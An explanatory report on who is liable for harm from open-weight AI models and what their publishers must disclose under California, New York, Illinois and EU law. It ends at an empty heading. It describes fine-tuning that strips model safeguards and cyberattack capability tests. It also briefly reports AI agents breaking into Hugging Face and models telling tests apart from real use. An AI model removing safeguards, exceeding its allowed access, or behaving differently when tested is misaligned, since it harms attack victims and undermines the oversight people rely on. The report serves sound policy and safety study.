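# Who is liable for harm from open-weight AI models, and what must their publishers disclose?

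## What happens when a model's weights are published, and who handles them afterwards?

An open-weight model is an artificial intelligence (AI) model whose weights anyone may download, run and change. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training. Together with a description of the model's structure, they are all anyone needs to run it. Moonshot AI, DeepSeek and Z.AI in China, and Meta, OpenAI and Amazon in the United States, have published the weights of large language models, the kind of model behind chatbots and coding assistants.

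Publishing a model's weights raises two legal questions: what a publisher must tell others about a danger it knows of, and who is legally responsible when someone uses the weights to do harm. The second has no agreed answer. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) write that it is "not yet settled" who is responsible once someone has modified a model for harmful purposes. Their guide, *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, comes from the safety organisation Concordia AI and Z.AI, which itself publishes open-weight models.

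Open-weight models are usually not open source in the traditional sense, though people often call them that. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) explains that open source traditionally means sharing the code, data and methods as well, and that many "open" AI releases leave out the training data or the full code. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) found that models with available training data fell from 79.3% of downloads in 2022 to 39% in 2025 on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models. Someone who has only the weights can run and alter the model, but must rely on the publisher to learn what went into it.

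Instead of publishing the weights, a company can offer the model as a service. It keeps the weights on its own computers, and customers send requests through a website, an app or an API (a connection that lets one program send requests to another). A company can also do both with the same model. Moonshot AI first offered its Kimi K3.1 Pro through its own apps and API in late October 2026, and promised in its *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* to release the weights by November 4. Once the weights were out, people no longer had to go through Moonshot to use the model and needed only a copy of the files and enough computing power.

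### What the publisher gives up

A company that serves a model itself can update its filters, cut off a customer, monitor how people use the model, or shut it down. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, lists these controls and notes that none of them works on a model whose weights users have downloaded.

When a publisher releases a model's weights, it first loses the ability to monitor how the model is used. A company that runs a model as a service can keep records of requests, which may reveal a customer who keeps asking for help with break-ins. When the model runs on somebody else's machine, the publisher receives no such records and, as Tse and colleagues observe, cannot trace a particular misuse to a person.

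The publisher also cannot refuse anyone a public download, so criminal groups can get the weights as soon as hobbyists can. A company that offers a model as a service, by contrast, can check who its customers are and close their accounts. Publishers attach licences that prohibit certain uses, but these are hard to enforce. Özcan and colleagues cite allegations that Meta's models ended up in Chinese military use, although Meta's licence explicitly prohibited it.

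*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) compares two OpenAI models that show how publishing weights limits a developer's ability to update or withdraw a model. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, and outside evaluators then found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI could go back to the previous version because it ran the model itself. It could not do the same with gpt-oss-120b, whose weights it published in August 2025. Users were downloading that model from Hugging Face more than three million times a month when the paper was written. If OpenAI had found a similar fault in it, the company could have posted a corrected version and asked people to switch, but the old copies would have kept working for anyone who kept them.

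Publishing the weights also weakens safeguards, the measures meant to stop a model from helping with harm. Some safeguards are filters, separate programs that check requests or answers, and whoever runs the weights can leave them out. Others are refusals that the developer has trained into the weights. Removing those usually takes fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller set of examples. Casper and colleagues conclude that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo the safeguards of any model, so a publisher can at most make removing them onerous. Keeping hazardous material out of the training data is more robust, since nobody can restore an ability that the model never learned. Even then, as Tse and colleagues note, a user can give the model the missing information when using it.

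Publication is therefore irreversible, while a company that keeps a model closed can still release its weights later. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) describes "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse", as reported by the technology news site The Decoder. This permanence is also a large part of why people want open weights. They can run the model privately, without sending data back to its maker, and build on it knowing that the maker cannot alter it or switch it off. A publisher cannot keep the power to withdraw a model from criminals without also keeping that power over every other user.

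Taking a model down cannot retrieve copies already made, but doing so early might limit how far the model spreads. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), a survey of models whose safeguards someone has deliberately removed, counted 3,471 such originals on Hugging Face between January 2024 and March 2026. Other people had repackaged each of them 2.4 times on average, mostly into compressed files that run on ordinary computers. These copies sit in separate accounts, some of them on other sites, so deleting the original leaves them in place. But three accounts did 52% of the repackaging, and a model that nobody has repackaged is, in practice, much less available to people who build applications.

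### From publisher to user

Several other parties may handle a model between its publisher and the person who types a request. Srikumar, Chmielinski and Chang (2024) mapped them in *Risk Mitigation Strategies for the Open Foundation Model Value Chain*, after a workshop that the non-profit Partnership on AI held with GitHub, a code-sharing site. The terms below are simpler than theirs.

The *publisher* is the organisation that trained the model and first released its weights. Before release, it has more information and control than anyone else. It can see the training data and its own test results, and it decides what to train out of the model, what to write in the documentation and whether to release the model at all. It can also release the model in stages. According to Tse and colleagues, Z.AI first gave vetted security partners access to its model GLM-5.3, then opened access more broadly,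 and published the full weights only after finishing its safety evaluations. Once the weights are out, the publisher has only indirect evidence of what happens to them, such as download counts, incident reports and modified versions that people post publicly.

The *host* stores the weights and lets others download them. Hugging Face is by far the most important host, with more than two million models. A typical page, such as the one for Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro*, has the files, a licence, instructions for running the model and a "model card", in which the publisher describes what it has released. A host can see what is on the page, which account uploaded it and how often people download the model. Longpre and colleagues, some of whom work at Hugging Face, could reconstruct weekly downloads back to June 2020 and count each user only once a day. Such records show how popular a model is,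 but not what anyone did with it. The host can delete a page or restrict access to it, but cannot control files that people have already downloaded.

A *modifier* changes a published model and may release the result. Most of this work is ordinary and useful, such as adapting a model to medicine or to a language the publisher neglected. Some modifiers aim to remove refusals. 10a Labs found at least 1,055 accounts that had released such models, most of them just once. Others weaken the safeguards by accident, because fine-tuning even on harmless data can erode them. Modifiers know what they have done to the model and can change nearly anything about its behaviour, but they do not know what the publisher found when testing the original unless the publisher has disclosed it.

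The *operator* runs a model on its own or rented computers and gives others access. Operators matter more as models grow. Kimi K3.1 Pro has 2.8 trillion weights, which take up about 5.6 terabytes at two bytes each. Rounding them to half a byte each still leaves 1.4 terabytes. According to the Chinese technology reporter 问舟 (2026), in *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*, that size all but rules out running the model on a single machine with a consumer graphics card. Most people who want to use a model that large will have to go through an operator with a data centre. The operator then holds many of the controls the publisher gave up. It can log requests, add filters, close accounts and replace the model, but only within its own service.

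Some operators advertise that their models don't refuse requests. 10a Labs describes one, Venice.ai, which offers 144 models, many of them mainstream. Venice.ai commissioned an "uncensored" version of a model by the French developer Mistral, and it sells access to uncensored models from $0.20 per million input tokens (word fragments). Community accounts repackaged the commissioned model 73 times.

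*Product builders* put a model inside a product, such as a customer-service chatbot or a document summariser. They can see how people use the product and can add their own instructions and filters. If they rent the model from an operator, they may have no access to the weights. 10a Labs found 1,643 applications on GitHub that used or recommended models without safeguards. It classed 411 as explicitly malicious and the rest as ambiguous because they could serve either legitimate or harmful ends.

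The *user* comes last and knows what the request is for. The parties earlier in the chain may not know this, and if the user runs the weights at home, nobody else sees the request.

Real cases rarely pass through all six in order. A user can download a small enough model straight from the host, without going through an operator. Moonshot AI is both publisher and operator of Kimi K3.1 Pro. Hugging Face stores models and also runs some for its visitors, and Srikumar and colleagues note that a host that does this may be able to monitor use much as an application developer can. They also warn that in such a complicated chain, responsibility can end up with no one. Assigning responsibility to whoever has control, as one argument proposes, is difficult because control is divided among several parties, and the party with the best information about a danger may have the least power over the person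 exploiting it.

### How close open-weight models are to the best closed ones

The best open-weight models are months behind the best closed ones. If they were years behind, much of this would matter less, since a determined attacker would get more help elsewhere. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured the lag as the time since a publicly available closed model first matched the open model's score on a general index of ability. On December 3, 2026, the lag was 93 days for Kimi K3.1 Pro, the leading open-weight model, and 177 days for Amazon's Ergo, the best American one. The research group Epoch AI, using its own index, put the average lag since January 2026 at four months.

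The gap between open and closed models seems to be somewhat wider in cyberattack and defence. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a continually updated page of findings, put GLM-5.3, the best open model on its cybersecurity index, six to seven months behind as of October 16, before Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro. In July, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* gave a range of four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. These figures compare open models with publicly available closed ones, and laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier in private.

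A model six months behind the leading ones is still a capable tool. In October, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had used security fixes for the Firefox browser, which were public but had not yet reached users, to build working attacks on six releases for about $1,000 each.

The strongest open-weight models (Kimi, GLM and DeepSeek's models) come from companies in China, so the publisher and the injured person may well be under different legal systems. Copies of the weights cross borders as easily as any other file, which is why *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes managing open-weight misuse as a shared international interest.

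### Two ways the law can reach these parties

California's SB 53 and the European Union's AI Act require certain developers to disclose information about their models, and regulators or public prosecutors enforce such statutes. These authorities can act even if nobody has been hurt, and fines normally go to the state. Liability to an injured person falls largely under tort law, the law of civil wrongs, which lets someone who has suffered harm sue for compensation. That person generally has to show that the defendant is legally responsible for the harm, and receives any money awarded. A publisher might therefore break a disclosure statute without injuring anyone, or comply fully and still be sued.

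Two forms of liability come up most often. Negligence is liability for harm caused by a failure to take reasonable care. Strict product liability is liability for harm caused by a defective product, and it doesn't require proof that the maker was careless. A supplier may also have a legal duty to warn others of dangers that it knows or should know about. A statute may create a safe harbour, which protects parties from liability if they meet stated conditions.

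### An example case

The following case is invented, and its facts stay the same throughout.

Firm A trains a language model and finds in testing that, with its safeguards removed, the model gives real help in breaking into hospital networks. A publishes the weights free of charge but leaves this finding out of the documentation. B downloads the weights, removes the model's refusals and releases the altered version. Site C hosts both versions. Company D runs B's version on its own computers and sells access to it. E, one of D's customers, uses the service to attack a hospital, and the attack injures a patient, F.

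A is the publisher, B the modifier, C the host, D the operator and E the user. There is no separate product builder. A knew of the danger but could not see E's requests. D could have seen them, but could not have learned of A's finding from the documentation. F never dealt with any of the five.

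## How much can a publisher know about the dangers before release?

A publisher can learn a lot about its model's dangers before release if it tests modified versions that an attacker could make. It will learn much less by testing only the version it plans to publish. The usual test measures how often a model refuses harmful requests, which helps predict how it will respond to ordinary users but not how it will behave once someone has removed the refusals. OpenAI tested what an attacker could turn gpt-oss-120b into and published the results.

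### OpenAI's attempt to make gpt-oss dangerous

Before releasing the weights of gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI trained versions of the model to be as harmful as possible. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) calls this malicious fine-tuning. Determined attackers may retrain any published model, so OpenAI wanted to know the worst they could do with this one. The researchers assumed an attacker with machine-learning expertise, the ability to collect specialist data and a computing budget of at least a million dollars. This attacker could not build a model like gpt-oss from scratch but could train it much further. OpenAI simulated this attacker using its own best training methods and kept the resulting models private.

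The researchers first trained a version that refused almost no unsafe request and still did about as well on general tests of ability. They then trained one version to excel at biology and another at cyberattack, to see whether either would reach the "High" level in OpenAI's safety policy. For biology, "High" means giving novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats, beyond what they could get elsewhere.

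The fine-tuned biology version could browse the web and had extra training on specialist material. On long questions about the stages of creating a biological threat, it beat the experts' score of about 20%. The model OpenAI planned to release scored zero on the same questions because it refused to answer, so its score didn't measure its ability.

It did less well on laboratory practice. One new test used 52 procedures that scientists had carried out but that were not available online. Each question introduced a mistake into a procedure, and the model had to work out what had gone wrong. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that every model scored below 36.4%, the 80th-percentile score among 12 experts with PhDs.

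OpenAI mainly compared the fine-tuned gpt-oss with o3, a closed model that it had already judged to be below High. Gpt-oss scored one point higher than o3 on a test of tacit laboratory knowledge and lower on the other three in-house biology tests. SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, ran four more tests and found the two models about equal on average. Gpt-oss was generally stronger than other open-weight models, though often by very little. It was level with Moonshot's Kimi K2 on tacit knowledge, slightly ahead of DeepSeek's R1-0528 at finding errors in published procedures, and clearly ahead only on the new test. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that this comparison understates what an attacker could get out of the other open-weight models, because OpenAI had not given them the same malicious training.

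For cybersecurity, OpenAI trained the model on 264 "capture the flag" challenges, exercises in which a contestant defeats a system's security to retrieve hidden text. It held back the professional-level challenges for the final test. The training raised the model's score on those by less than the margin of error, leaving it three percentage points below o3's. OpenAI also tried the models on five simulated computer networks. No model, including o3, completed an attack on any of them without hints.

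OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group concluded that gpt-oss had not reached High in either field, and the company published the weights. Wallace and colleagues say the release might add a small amount of new biological capability to what open models already offered. Outside experts also reviewed the method and made 22 recommendations. OpenAI acted on 11, including nine of the 12 that the reviewers marked highly urgent.

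The study probably didn't find the true maximum. The training sets were small and contained no real, previously unknown software flaws, and the tools were basic. The researchers also did not try restoring the dangerous documents that OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data. OpenAI set the threshold, ran most of the tests and made the decision itself. Outsiders can still see what the company looked for and found, which is more than most publishers offer. Casper and colleagues checked the documentation of ten of the most downloaded language models released between January and October 2025. Only the gpt-oss documentation included any test of a tampered version, though other publishers may have run such tests without reporting them.

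### What has changed since

The cybersecurity results have become outdated fastest. Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the failures to general weaknesses in how the model worked. It managed its time badly, made mistakes with its tools and gave up on promising approaches too soon. These weaknesses should shrink as models improve at long tasks of any kind, even if no one trains them for cyberattack.

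By July 2026 an open-weight model could sometimes finish a simulated attack alone. Britain's AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested Moonshot's Kimi K3, the predecessor of K3.1 Pro, shortly before Moonshot released the weights. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes a 32-step attack on a simulated company network of about 20 machines, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and completed the attack in one of ten attempts. GLM-5.2, the most capable open-weight model in this field a month earlier, averaged 11 steps, and the strongest American closed models averaged 28.5. OpenAI used different networks in its 2025 tests, so the difference in results is not an exact measure of progress.

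Kimi K3 was weaker at turning known software flaws into working attacks. The institutes gave it 41 flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine. It never achieved the most serious outcome, running code of the attacker's choice, while the best closed models did so on 20 flaws on average. *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, by the security tester Irregular, similarly found that Kimi K3 was much more reliable in long attacks than earlier open models but had no verified success on the harder of two sets of challenges.

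The institutes also found that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of this. An attacker would therefore not have needed to modify it first. The original gpt-oss had not refused OpenAI's cybersecurity exercises either. According to Just Security, a law and policy site, CAISI has published five reports on Chinese open-weight models since January 2025 and found consistently weak safeguards. One DeepSeek model complied with every request for help with hacking and online scams.

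The British and American results are preliminary. The way Moonshot hosted the model limited which tests the institutes could run. The simulated network had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, and its designers had deliberately included a way in. Completing the simulation shows that the model can attack a small, poorly defended network once it has initial access, but not that it could disable a well-run hospital's network.

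### How well safeguards survive modification

A publisher that finds a danger may add safeguards and release the model anyway, but safeguards added after the main training generally have not lasted. Casper and colleagues note that inventors of such defences often report that they resist training on thousands or tens of thousands of examples. When other researchers attack them, even the best fail within several hundred steps of fine-tuning, where a step is one small update of the weights.

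These claims are hard to compare because each team chooses its own attacks and measures. *TamperBench* (2026) calls this a crisis of reproducible and realistic evaluation. It offers a common set of nine attacks and tests 21 open-weight models against them. Without an agreed test, a statement that a model "resists tampering" tells readers very little unless the publisher also states which attacks it tried and for how long.

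Filtering the training data has done better. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, some on the full data and others on data without biology texts that could help in making weapons. A keyword search flagged suspect documents, and in one version a small classifier then reviewed some of them to keep the harmless ones. The strictest filter removed 8% to 9% of all documents, and filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used in training.

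The filtered models did much worse on questions related to biological threats and no worse on unrelated subjects. They also withstood up to 10,000 steps of retraining on the kind of material that had been filtered out, more than ten times as many as the best defences added after training. How much protection this gives depends on what an attacker lacks. An attacker would need little computing power, since each attack took about 17 hours on two specialist chips. O'Brien and colleagues think that getting good training material might be an obstacle, because the research dataset they used, together with its tests, cost more than $200,000 to produce. Casper and colleagues, several of whom also worked on the filtering study, say it is unclear how much of an obstacle this would be.

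The filtered models could still find an answer when the researchers gave them a passage containing it. A second defence helped with this, but none of the defences the team tried withstood an attacker who both retrained the model and supplied the information.

OpenAI's result with gpt-oss was less encouraging. The company roughly halved the amount of biology in several of the model's training datasets, then compared it with o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability trained without this reduction. It found no clear difference in biology. The two studies are compatible, because O'Brien and colleagues tried to remove all the text on a subject, while halving it leaves plenty to learn from. A publisher that says it "filtered" its data could mean that it removed some of the text or that it tried to remove all of it.

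Newer work suggests that developers can do more during training than leave material out of the data. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) actively suppressed medical knowledge while training on filtered data. To restore the model to the level of an unfiltered one, an attacker then needed more than 20 times as much medical text as after filtering alone. But their result is for models with one billion weights, a tiny fraction of the size of Kimi K3.1 Pro.

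None of this transfers easily to hacking. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) finds that filtering training data seems to work better for broad fields of knowledge than for narrow behaviours. Casper and colleagues leave open whether filtering can separate offensive hacking from defensive security, which draw on much the same knowledge. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) also describes such dual-use material as hard to filter, but still rates filtering as safer than relying on current post-training safeguards. The danger Firm A found in the example case involves this kind of material, because a model that knew nothing about breaking into hospital networks would also be of little use to the people who protect them.

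### What a release adds to existing dangers

A publisher that finds a danger in its model may argue that criminals could already get the same help elsewhere. This argument concerns marginal risk, the harm a release adds to what existing tools already allow. Suppose a publisher removes its model's safeguards and tests it on 100 tasks involved in attacking computer networks, and the model completes 40. The table, with invented figures, shows how much the release adds, depending on what the publisher compares the model with.

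| What an attacker could use instead | Tasks completed | Tasks the release adds |
|---|---|---|
| A search engine and free hacking tools | 10 | 30 |
| A closed model with its safeguards on | 15 | 25 |
| The same closed model with its safeguards off | 60 | 0 |
| The best open-weight model already published | 36 | 4 |

The subtraction is correct in every row, but some rows are more relevant than others. Outsiders can't switch off a closed model's safeguards, although they can sometimes trick their way past them. OpenAI's biology tests compared gpt-oss with a version of o3 that did not refuse, as an upper limit on what an attacker could get by tricking the public version. If tricking o3 is harder than that comparison assumes, gpt-oss added more to what attackers can do than the difference in scores. AISI makes a similar distinction for cyberattacks, warning in a passage quoted by the newsletter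 Import AI (2026) that defenders have a short window before today's leading abilities "may become accessible without the same safeguards".

A total also doesn't show which tasks the model completed. Four extra tasks might be trivial, or they might be the four that every earlier tool failed. Tse and colleagues recommend paying particular attention to these "bottleneck" abilities, which determine whether an attack can succeed.

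A publisher's estimate of how much danger its model adds can change when other open models are released. OpenAI at first compared gpt-oss mainly with DeepSeek's R1-0528, and SecureBio found that the fine-tuned gpt-oss generally did better. Two more Chinese models, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking, came out during the work. OpenAI added them to the comparison and concluded that gpt-oss did not significantly advance what open models could do in biology. Had OpenAI finished before they came out, the same gpt-oss scores would have suggested a larger advance.

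The danger a model adds can rise or fall after release. If somebody else publishes a stronger model, the first one adds less danger. But better software for running models, or new data for fine-tuning, can make old weights more dangerous than they were when the publisher tested them. If closed models become harder to trick into helping criminals, an open model of the same ability becomes more useful to criminals by comparison.

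Each release also raises the baseline for the next. In the example, ten successive releases that each added four tasks would take the best open-weight model from 36 tasks to 76, and every publisher could truthfully call its own contribution small. Wallace and colleagues warn of this and recommend considering absolute risk as well. Tse and colleagues want publishers to review the accumulated trend periodically. Marginal risk is a fair measure of what one release changed, but a publisher that relies on it should state the baseline it used and the date.

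### Describing the attacker before testing

Test results also depend on the kind of attacker the testers assume. Zhang argues that developers routinely leave this unstated or describe it inconsistently, and proposes that publishers write a profile of the attacker before they test. The profile would grade six attributes: technical sophistication, prior knowledge of the field, organisational capacity, operational infrastructure, money and time. Zhang compares this to the plan that medical researchers register before a trial, which commits them to a method before they see the results. A publisher that had recorded such a profile could not easily dismiss a worrying result by calling the simulated attacker unrealistic.

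OpenAI described its imagined attacker's skills, data and money, but did not specify how long the attacker would keep trying or whether they needed to avoid detection, both of which affect what the scores mean. Wallace and colleagues estimated that their cyberattack model would need 367 attempts to reach 75% on the professional challenges. Someone searching open-source code for flaws on a private machine might well make that many attempts, but someone attacking a live system would risk detection long before the last one.

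A profile can also mislead if it assumes that attackers work alone. Tse and colleagues distinguish four kinds of actor, from ordinary users to organisations with resources comparable to an AI developer's. They point out that ordinary users don't need the skill to strip a model's safeguards, because someone more capable can do it once and post the result. In the example case, E attacks the hospital with a model that B altered and D runs. If A had profiled E as an unskilled customer and left out B and D, it would have badly underestimated what E could do.

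### Dangers found and dangers missed

Tests are much better at finding a danger than at ruling one out. Zhang quotes David Krueger, a professor of machine learning, who told Canada's House of Commons in February 2026 that existing tests can show that a system is dangerous but "cannot show that it is safe". A model that completes an attack in a test has the ability, but when a model fails, the testers may have used the wrong tools or stopped too soon. Tse and colleagues add that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, which makes a reassuring result harder to trust. Most of OpenAI's biology tests were harmless stand-ins for dangerous tasks. No test of a model can predict how many people will try to misuse it.

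This limits what anyone can expect of testing. Anthropic, which sells access to closed models, argued in July 2026 that pre-release tests should settle whether open-weight models pose a greater risk, and that nobody should assume wide access helps defenders more than attackers. Testing is a better guide than assumption, but by Zhang's account, Anthropic had acknowledged in February that even after extensive tests it could not confidently rule out that its Claude Opus 4.6 would help moderately resourced state programmes to develop weapons of mass destruction.

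Disclosure and liability can depend instead on whether the publisher found a particular danger, or would have found it with a reasonable test, which is easier to establish. A found one, and the injured patient, F, could rely on A's test results if F can obtain them. If a publisher never tested for the danger, an injured person would first have to show which test it should have run and what that test would have revealed.

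What counts as a reasonable test depends on the publisher's means. Few could repeat OpenAI's study in full. It is far easier to repeat the ordinary tests on a version of the model without refusals, since many people outside the big laboratories already make such versions. If the publisher of a highly capable model measures only refusals, it has skipped a check that many hobbyists could help it run. Hardly any publisher reported doing worst-case testing in 2025, but Tse and colleagues now treat it as a necessary step before an open-weight release, so skipping it is harder to excuse today than it was then.

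Outside testers can also tell a publisher about a danger it missed. UK AISI and CAISI first published their assessment of Kimi K3 on July 23, 2026, four days before Moonshot's deadline for releasing the weights. They found that the model's safeguards did not prevent it from attempting cyberattacks. TechInformed reported that Moonshot then released the weights. Whatever its own tests had shown, the company could have read the finding before the release.

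## What do statutes require a publisher to disclose?

As of December 2026, most publishers of open-weight models have no statutory duty to tell the public about a danger they have found. California and the European Union have disclosure laws in force, and New York's takes effect on January 1, 2027, but the stricter duties in these laws apply only above certain thresholds of computing power or revenue. Consumer protection law has no such thresholds, but it is easier to apply to false statements than to a failure to disclose.

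### California's SB 53

SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on January 1, 2026. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), it applies to "frontier developers", who train a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 computing operations, including any fine-tuning they do afterwards. A frontier developer is *large* if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

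California's computing threshold is very high. As a rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per token for each weight the model uses, and large models often use only some of their weights for each token. A model that uses 100 billion weights per token and trains on 40 trillion tokens needs about 2.4 × 10^25 operations, a quarter of the threshold. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) concludes that SB 53 misses most open-weight models, because the few models known or projected to exceed the threshold are closed. California's legislature foresaw this problem and wrote into the statute that models behind the frontier may one day pose catastrophic risks and need further legislation.

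Publishing weights does not exempt a developer above the threshold. SB 53 defines "deploy" as making a model available to others "for use, modification, copying, or combination with other software", which fairly describes an open-weight release.

Large frontier developers must write, publish and follow a safety framework. It must explain how the company identifies and reduces catastrophic risks, uses outside testers and reviews the results before deployment. A publisher can take all of these steps for an open-weight model before release. After release, it must still review the framework every year and can revise it, but it cannot apply new safeguards to copies that people already have. The framework's provisions on protecting weights from theft cover only unreleased weights.

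Every frontier developer must also publish a transparency report by the time it releases a new or substantially modified model. The basic report must give the company's website, a way to contact the company, the release date, and the model's languages, output types, intended uses and restrictions, but it need not mention any danger. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic-risk assessments, the results, and the extent of outside evaluators' involvement. A model card can serve as the report. The deadline suits open-weight models because the publisher can still withhold the model when the report is due. But SB 53 does not require the publisher to update the report if it learns of a new danger after release.

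Much depends on the definition of catastrophic risk, which is a foreseeable and material risk that the model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, escaping its developer's or user's control, or committing a cyberattack or serious crime "with no meaningful human oversight". A model that helps a human hacker at each step therefore seems to fall outside the definition, however much damage the hacker does, but one that runs the attack alone is covered. Kimi K3 completed an attack alone once in ten attempts on a simulated network, so some open-weight models may already be close to falling within it.

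SB 53 also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except those made reasonably and in good faith. This ban works as well for open weights as for closed models, because it depends on what the publisher knows and says rather than on who controls the copies. It covers only statements, so a publisher that never mentions a test does not violate it by staying silent, although a risk summary that leaves out the worst result could be misleading.

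### Reporting incidents under SB 53

Frontier developers must report a "critical safety incident" to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. A publisher that receives no usage records may never discover the incident. A hospital or an operator is more likely to notice it, and members of the public can also report incidents.

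The definition of an incident also fits open weights poorly. It includes unauthorised modification of a model's weights that results in death or injury, but if the publisher's licence lets anyone modify the model, someone who removes its refusals has arguably done nothing unauthorised. Harm from a catastrophic risk also counts, but the threshold of 50 people or $1 billion applies again. The remaining types of incident are loss of control that causes death or injury, and a model deceiving its developer in a way that raises catastrophic risk.

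Even a serious attack can fall outside these rules. OpenAI's experimental agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, but California decided that the attack did not meet the reporting threshold, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026).

Under SB 53, only California's Attorney General can sue for penalties, which go up to $1 million per violation and apply only to large frontier developers. Smaller frontier developers have duties under the law but face no fine for ignoring them. *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, objects that the state has no systematic way to check compliance and must rely on press reports, whistleblowers and its own suspicions. The law does protect employees who assess safety risks if they report a violation or a substantial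 danger. *Trust but Verify* (2026), from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, is more sympathetic and treats the law as a way to gather evidence for later policy. It notes that California must still decide, among other things, how detailed the frameworks should be.

### New York and Illinois

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* will apply from January 1, 2027. The state rewrote it in March 2026 to match SB 53, and it now has the same thresholds, the same ban on misleading statements, and nearly the same requirements for a framework and release report. It gives developers less time to report an incident, 72 hours from when they determine that one has occurred or learn enough to reasonably believe so. Large developers can be fined up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the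 RAISE Act* gives the original maximums as $10 million and $30 million.

The Act covers any frontier model developed, deployed or operated even partly in New York. Weights that anyone can download will almost certainly run there, so a publisher in Beijing could have to file the same reports as one in Manhattan, although New York might struggle to collect a fine from the Beijing publisher. Companies that only host, use or build on other developers' models are not covered, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The firm also notes that New York's Department of Financial Services can write further rules, a power California's agency largely lacks. The department could use that power to require more disclosure about open-weight releases.

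RAISE gives injured people no right to sue. It also expressly preserves a large developer's right to argue that someone else caused the harm, which is the argument a publisher of open weights is most likely to make.

Illinois passed a similar law in July 2026. It takes effect on January 1, 2027, but large developers do not have to publish a framework or undergo independent audits until 2028, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). An auditor might find a test result that the publisher had left out, whereas California and New York have no routine way to find such omissions. A federal challenge or one of the bills now before Congress could still overturn all three laws.

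### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act has covered general-purpose models, including large language models, since August 2, 2025. Article 53 requires a model's provider, normally its publisher, to:

- keep technical documentation, including test results, for regulators who request it;
- give companies that build on the model enough information to understand its abilities and limits;
- adopt a policy for complying with copyright law;
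- publish a summary of the training content.

Under the EU AI Act, a publisher that releases a model under a free and open-source licence, and makes its weights, architecture and usage information public, need only adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Chae and colleagues observe that a model card can often supply the architecture and usage information. Licences that allow only research or non-commercial use do not qualify under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines.

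An exempt publisher must therefore summarise its training data but need not disclose what its safety tests found. The exemption makes sense if openness already gives people the information they need, but they cannot learn the test results by inspecting the published weights.

The exemption does not apply to models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes once training exceeds 10^25 operations. California's threshold is ten times higher, so the model in the example above, at 2.4 × 10^25, would fall in this category but would not be covered by SB 53. Article 55 requires the provider to test the model, including adversarially, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office, and protect the model against theft and attack. The provider owes these duties mainly to the regulator, and Article 55 does not require it to announce a dangerous result.

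The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, explains how companies can meet the AI Act's requirements. Signing is voluntary, and Meta refused, but companies can use the Code to show that they comply. Under its safety chapter, signatories must give the AI Office a risk framework and a report on each model. They must publish summaries only where that is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk.

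The Code covers hacking much more broadly than SB 53 does. One of the systemic risks it names is a model enabling sophisticated cyberattacks, including attacks on critical infrastructure, so the risk is covered even when a human carries out the attack. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that the Code's deadlines for reporting incidents also vary with severity. They run from two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for serious harm to health, and harm to a single person can be enough. A publisher of open weights still has to learn that its model was involved before it can report an incident.

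Under the EU's 2024 timetable, the Commission could begin fining providers of general-purpose models on August 2, 2026. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Publishers have until August 2027 to make models released before August 2025 comply. Someone who modifies a model enough can also become a provider.

### Can silence be deceptive?

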